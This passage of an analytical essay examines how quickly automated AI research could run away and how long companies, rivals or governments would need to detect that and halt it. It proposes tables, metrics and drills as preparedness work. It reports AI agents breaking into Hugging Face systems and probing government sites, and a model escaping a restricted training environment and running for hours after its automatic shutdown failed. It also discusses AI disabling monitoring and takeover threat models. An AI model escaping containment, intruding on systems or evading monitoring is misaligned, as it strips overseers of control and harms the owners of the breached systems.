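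The larger values of β need some justification. If better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, as Davidson argues, β rises to 0.35 and the time left is just under ten months. On the original assumptions, β would reach 0.5 only if each doubling of efficiency multiplied useful labour by nearly 6 instead of 2, and it would reach 1 only if the multiple were about 18. That could happen if software gains made AI researchers better as well as more numerous. Forethought argues that new capabilities have recently added more to AI's usefulness than efficiency gains have, so this is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect.

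The time left also depends on the starting growth rate. At β = 0.5, it is 11 months if efficiency originally grew threefold a year and 5 months if it grew tenfold.

Under the formula, whatever the value of β, if feedback alone takes a year to double the pace, only one more year is left. In the example, 1/g would fall from 6.7 months to 3.35 in the first year and reach zero in the second. Waiting for the pace to double before raising an alarm therefore uses half of the time, and waiting for it to quadruple uses three-quarters.

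The data don't support using this to set a date for Anthropic, where the faster trend began in October 2025. METR compared the average pace over the whole year with the average before it, and it thinks causes other than AI mattered a lot at first. The loop also still depends mostly on people.

### What the equation leaves out

As Ord objected, the equation ignores the time needed to train each new model. The AI Futures Project changed its own forecasting model for this reason in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If a development cycle takes three months, only one new generation of models fits within the time given in the bottom row of the table. A three-month runaway is therefore hard to believe unless the cycle also gets much shorter.

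Chip shortages could slow progress further, and β may fall as the easy ideas run out. All of these would lengthen the time left or stop the runaway.

The equation also omits the point at which people lose control. This omission is more worrying and has the opposite effect, because people could lose control long before growth is anywhere near infinite. An AI system would not need to be infinitely capable to disable the monitoring meant to catch it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

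Theft could also shorten the time left to stop. If another country steals a model that can do AI research, or the recipe for training it, stopping work at the original company no longer stops the runaway acceleration. The AI Futures Project thinks that if a US company trained such a model soon, China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the model itself.

### Published estimates of the speed

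Forethought's 2025 report concludes that the first AI able to fully automate AI research could lead to far more advanced AI within months, even with no extra chips. This assumes that the feedback from better AI to faster research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and that researchers find ways around the shortage of compute for experiments and the time it takes to train each model. Forethought considers such workarounds plausible. The estimate starts from full automation, so it doesn't cover how soon that would happen.

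A September 2026 paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, makes a similar argument with more recent data. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They cite an Anthropic figure that in August AI completed 26% of the company's internal R&D work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. They also estimate that a leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, while only thousands of people work on frontier AI today.

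Dong Jing (董静) describes the paper's main calculation in a Chinese news article, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. Studies of three areas of AI research put r, the return to research effort, at about 1.2 to 1.9. If AI research is fully automated and returns like these continue, progress could become ten times as fast in about a year and a half, so a year of today's progress would take about five weeks. This result is close to the β = 0.2 row of the table, although the paper also starts counting at full automation.

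*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) lists factors that the pioneers say could prevent such an explosion: limited compute, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs.

Full automation may be close. In the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's findings to mean that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They forecast when a company will have a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that it would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

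| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in staff's own estimates of their labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the trend in how much of its R&D Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the project's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

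All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, so they expect the later steps to follow quickly.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all rely on data from one company. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also changed a lot. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had, largely because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Less than a year later, METR's findings suggested a larger speed-up than the model had predicted. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Given how far the findings departed from that forecast,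 the model's error bars should be wide in both directions.

Cotra gives the most alarming date, with a simple extrapolation that arrives at superintelligence within a year. It assumes that AI has made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast and that better AI keeps raising that figure. She calls the extrapolation "naive" and considers the tenfold figure very uncertain. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, takes "naive" as an acknowledgment of how much the argument simplifies, but still wants an emergency stop almost immediately. The extrapolation depends on acceleration compounding, which may not happen if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

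Tom Davidson, whose models underlie several of these estimates, is more cautious. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) breaks the loop into three stages and considers what METR's findings imply for each. More capable AI seems to add much more research labour than he had thought. The effect of extra labour on total research effort, and of total effort on progress, each seem slightly larger than he had thought. He now considers full automation much closer but has only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress will keep accelerating after it. A shortage of compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and he thinks the outcome "could still go either way".

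Davidson usefully separates whether AI research becomes fully automated from whether a runaway follows. Full automation in 2027 would not guarantee a runaway, because the loop could still fizzle out. But if a runaway did follow, people would have to stop it within months, and those months might begin next year.

### How long responses have taken so far

The speed-up at Anthropic is the best real test of how quickly anyone can confirm a change of pace. Anthropic's private estimate that progress was almost twice as fast accompanied its August 2026 risk report, about ten months after the faster trend began. Chan and Huamani report that METR's inquiry took about 11 weeks. The public learned the result on 5 November, 13 months after the change. Statistical tests running on Anthropic's data from the start might have raised an alarm much sooner, and a team already inside the company wouldn't have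 needed 11 weeks to become familiar with its work.

OpenAI has responded much faster to alarms about security. In July its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company immediately stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. The early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities added to the concern. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

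Neither event was an alarm about the pace of progress, though OpenAI says rapid progress in its own research made the work more urgent. Stopping was quick, but restarting was slow because staff had to check each kind of work separately before it could resume. A significant amount was still on hold when OpenAI published its account. The company says the new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

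In September, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. One of its research models had escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, so the model kept working for about two and a half more hours, until staff shut it down by hand. Within a week, OpenAI had suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

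A company can therefore stop a single run in hours and much of its frontier work in days. Confirming a change of pace takes far longer, because an acceleration is a trend that people can explain in several ways, unlike an escape, which is a single event with a record of what happened. Better shutdown systems would help, since this one failed, but faster detection and confirmation would save more time.

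A company could save time by treating alarms about pace the way OpenAI treats its most serious security alerts. OpenAI's staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Similarly, the company would stop training more capable models as soon as an indicator crossed its threshold, and start again if investigators found a harmless explanation. Investigators would then check the alarm during the halt rather than before it. The company would halt needlessly more often, but each needless halt might last only weeks.

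A halt also has to cover enough of the company. When OpenAI cut the computing power for Astra-class training experiments in August, about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Moving chips to another model that can also do AI research does very little to stop a feedback loop.

### Who could order a halt

A company acting alone can stop fastest because it needs nobody's permission, but it is also the most likely to hesitate. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its August pause only days after Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime.

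It may still be worthwhile for a company to halt alone. If the warning concerns the leading company, its closest rival may need several months to reach the same point, which gives the leader time to investigate and to persuade others. After that, the halt has little effect on the overall danger unless the rival stops too.

Rivals could agree to halt together. Anthropic has said it would join a coordinated slowdown if its competitors verifiably slowed down too. This condition is reasonable, but meeting it takes preparation. Inspectors would need access to records of all of a company's computing power, because inspectors who watched only Astra in August would have missed the shift to other models. Competition law is another obstacle. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Companies that had to settle the legal position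 after an alarm could easily lose months.

A government could bind every company in its territory and give them legal cover to cooperate. But Chan and Huamani note that President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, so the US government is far from doing this. The September warning, whose signatories include senior scientists at OpenAI and Microsoft, calls for governments to have a clearer view of how far AI research has been automated and ways to pause it. It warns that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close".

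The research organisation RAND recommends preparing even without agreement on how likely automated AI research is to accelerate out of control. Its strategy, summarised in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), includes "break-glass" plans for a crisis, expert regulators, and technology for checking that other countries keep to an agreement. These all take time to build but could make a decision to stop much faster.

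No government can halt research in another country, so a lasting stop would need at least the US and China to agree. In the debate Patel hosted, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how likely an explosion is, but both thought the US should stop antagonising China if it may soon need a treaty. Negotiating a treaty from scratch after an alarm would almost certainly take longer than all but the slowest runaways in the first table.

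### When the lead time is long enough

The next table compares the time the formula gives before the runaway becomes unstoppable with the detection delay. Both start when the pace doubles. The detection delay is either 4 months, for smooth progress with monthly readings, or 12 months, which is closer to Anthropic's case. Lead time is the formula's time minus the detection delay.

The last four columns show whether a halt would come in time. A company is assumed to need 0.5 months if it halts first and investigates afterwards, or 3 months if it investigates first, because an inquiry like METR's adds about 2.5 months. Rivals need another 2.5 months to agree, for a total of 5.5, and a government needs 8.5 months in total. The figures for rivals and governments are guesses, since neither has ever carried out such a halt.

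| β | Detection delay | Lead time | Company halts first | Company investigates first | Rivals agree | Government orders it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 months | 12.7 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.2 | 12 months | 4.7 months | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 0.5 | 4 months | 2.7 months | Yes | No | No | No |
| 0.5 | 12 months | None | No | No | No | No |
| 1 | 4 months | None | No | No | No | No |
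| 1 | 12 months | None | No | No | No | No |

At Davidson and Houlden's central value of β = 0.05, even the slowest response would finish with years left. At 0.2, early detection gives everyone time to act, but at 0.5 it helps only a company willing to halt before it is sure. At 1, no response based on measuring the pace is fast enough, and only limits set in advance could work.

These results assume an optimistic deadline. If people lose control when the pace reaches four times today's, the deadline arrives once three-quarters of the remaining time has passed. In the first row, the government's order would come with almost no time to spare, and in the second, only a company that halted first would succeed.

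The table may be too pessimistic in two other ways. Its detection delays come from tests for a pace that doubles once and then stays constant. In a runaway, the pace keeps rising, so the signal gets stronger every month. If training takes months, a real runaway would also be slower than the formula implies, particularly in the bottom rows.

### Measurements and drills that would settle it

The most useful measurement would be 1/g, the number of months a company's software efficiency takes to grow 2.7-fold, which the company could calculate and plot each quarter. Fast but steady progress would produce a level line. A one-off gain would make the line dip and then recover. In a runaway with a constant β, the line would fall straight towards zero, and extending it would give the date it would get there. For example, readings of 6.7, 5.0 and 3.35 months taken six months apart would reach zero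 a year after the last one, and the slope would put β at 0.28.

Outsiders can't do this with today's data. Epoch AI's range for efficiency growth is twofold to fiftyfold a year, so a 2.7-fold gain could take anywhere from 3 to 17 months. That range is wider than the entire fall in the example. Companies have much better figures for their own software, and METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic that the public version leaves out. Companies could report the trend to a government in confidence, along with the length of their development cycle.

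The response times are easier to measure because nobody has to wait for a runaway. Companies could hold unannounced drills in which evaluators present invented alarming readings, then time how long it takes to check them, decide what to do and stop the training clusters. OpenAI didn't discover that its automatic shutdown didn't work until it needed it, and a drill might have revealed the fault earlier. Several companies could run a joint drill with a regulator and with inspectors checking each company's compute. The recorded times could replace the guesses in the table and would show which step to shorten first.
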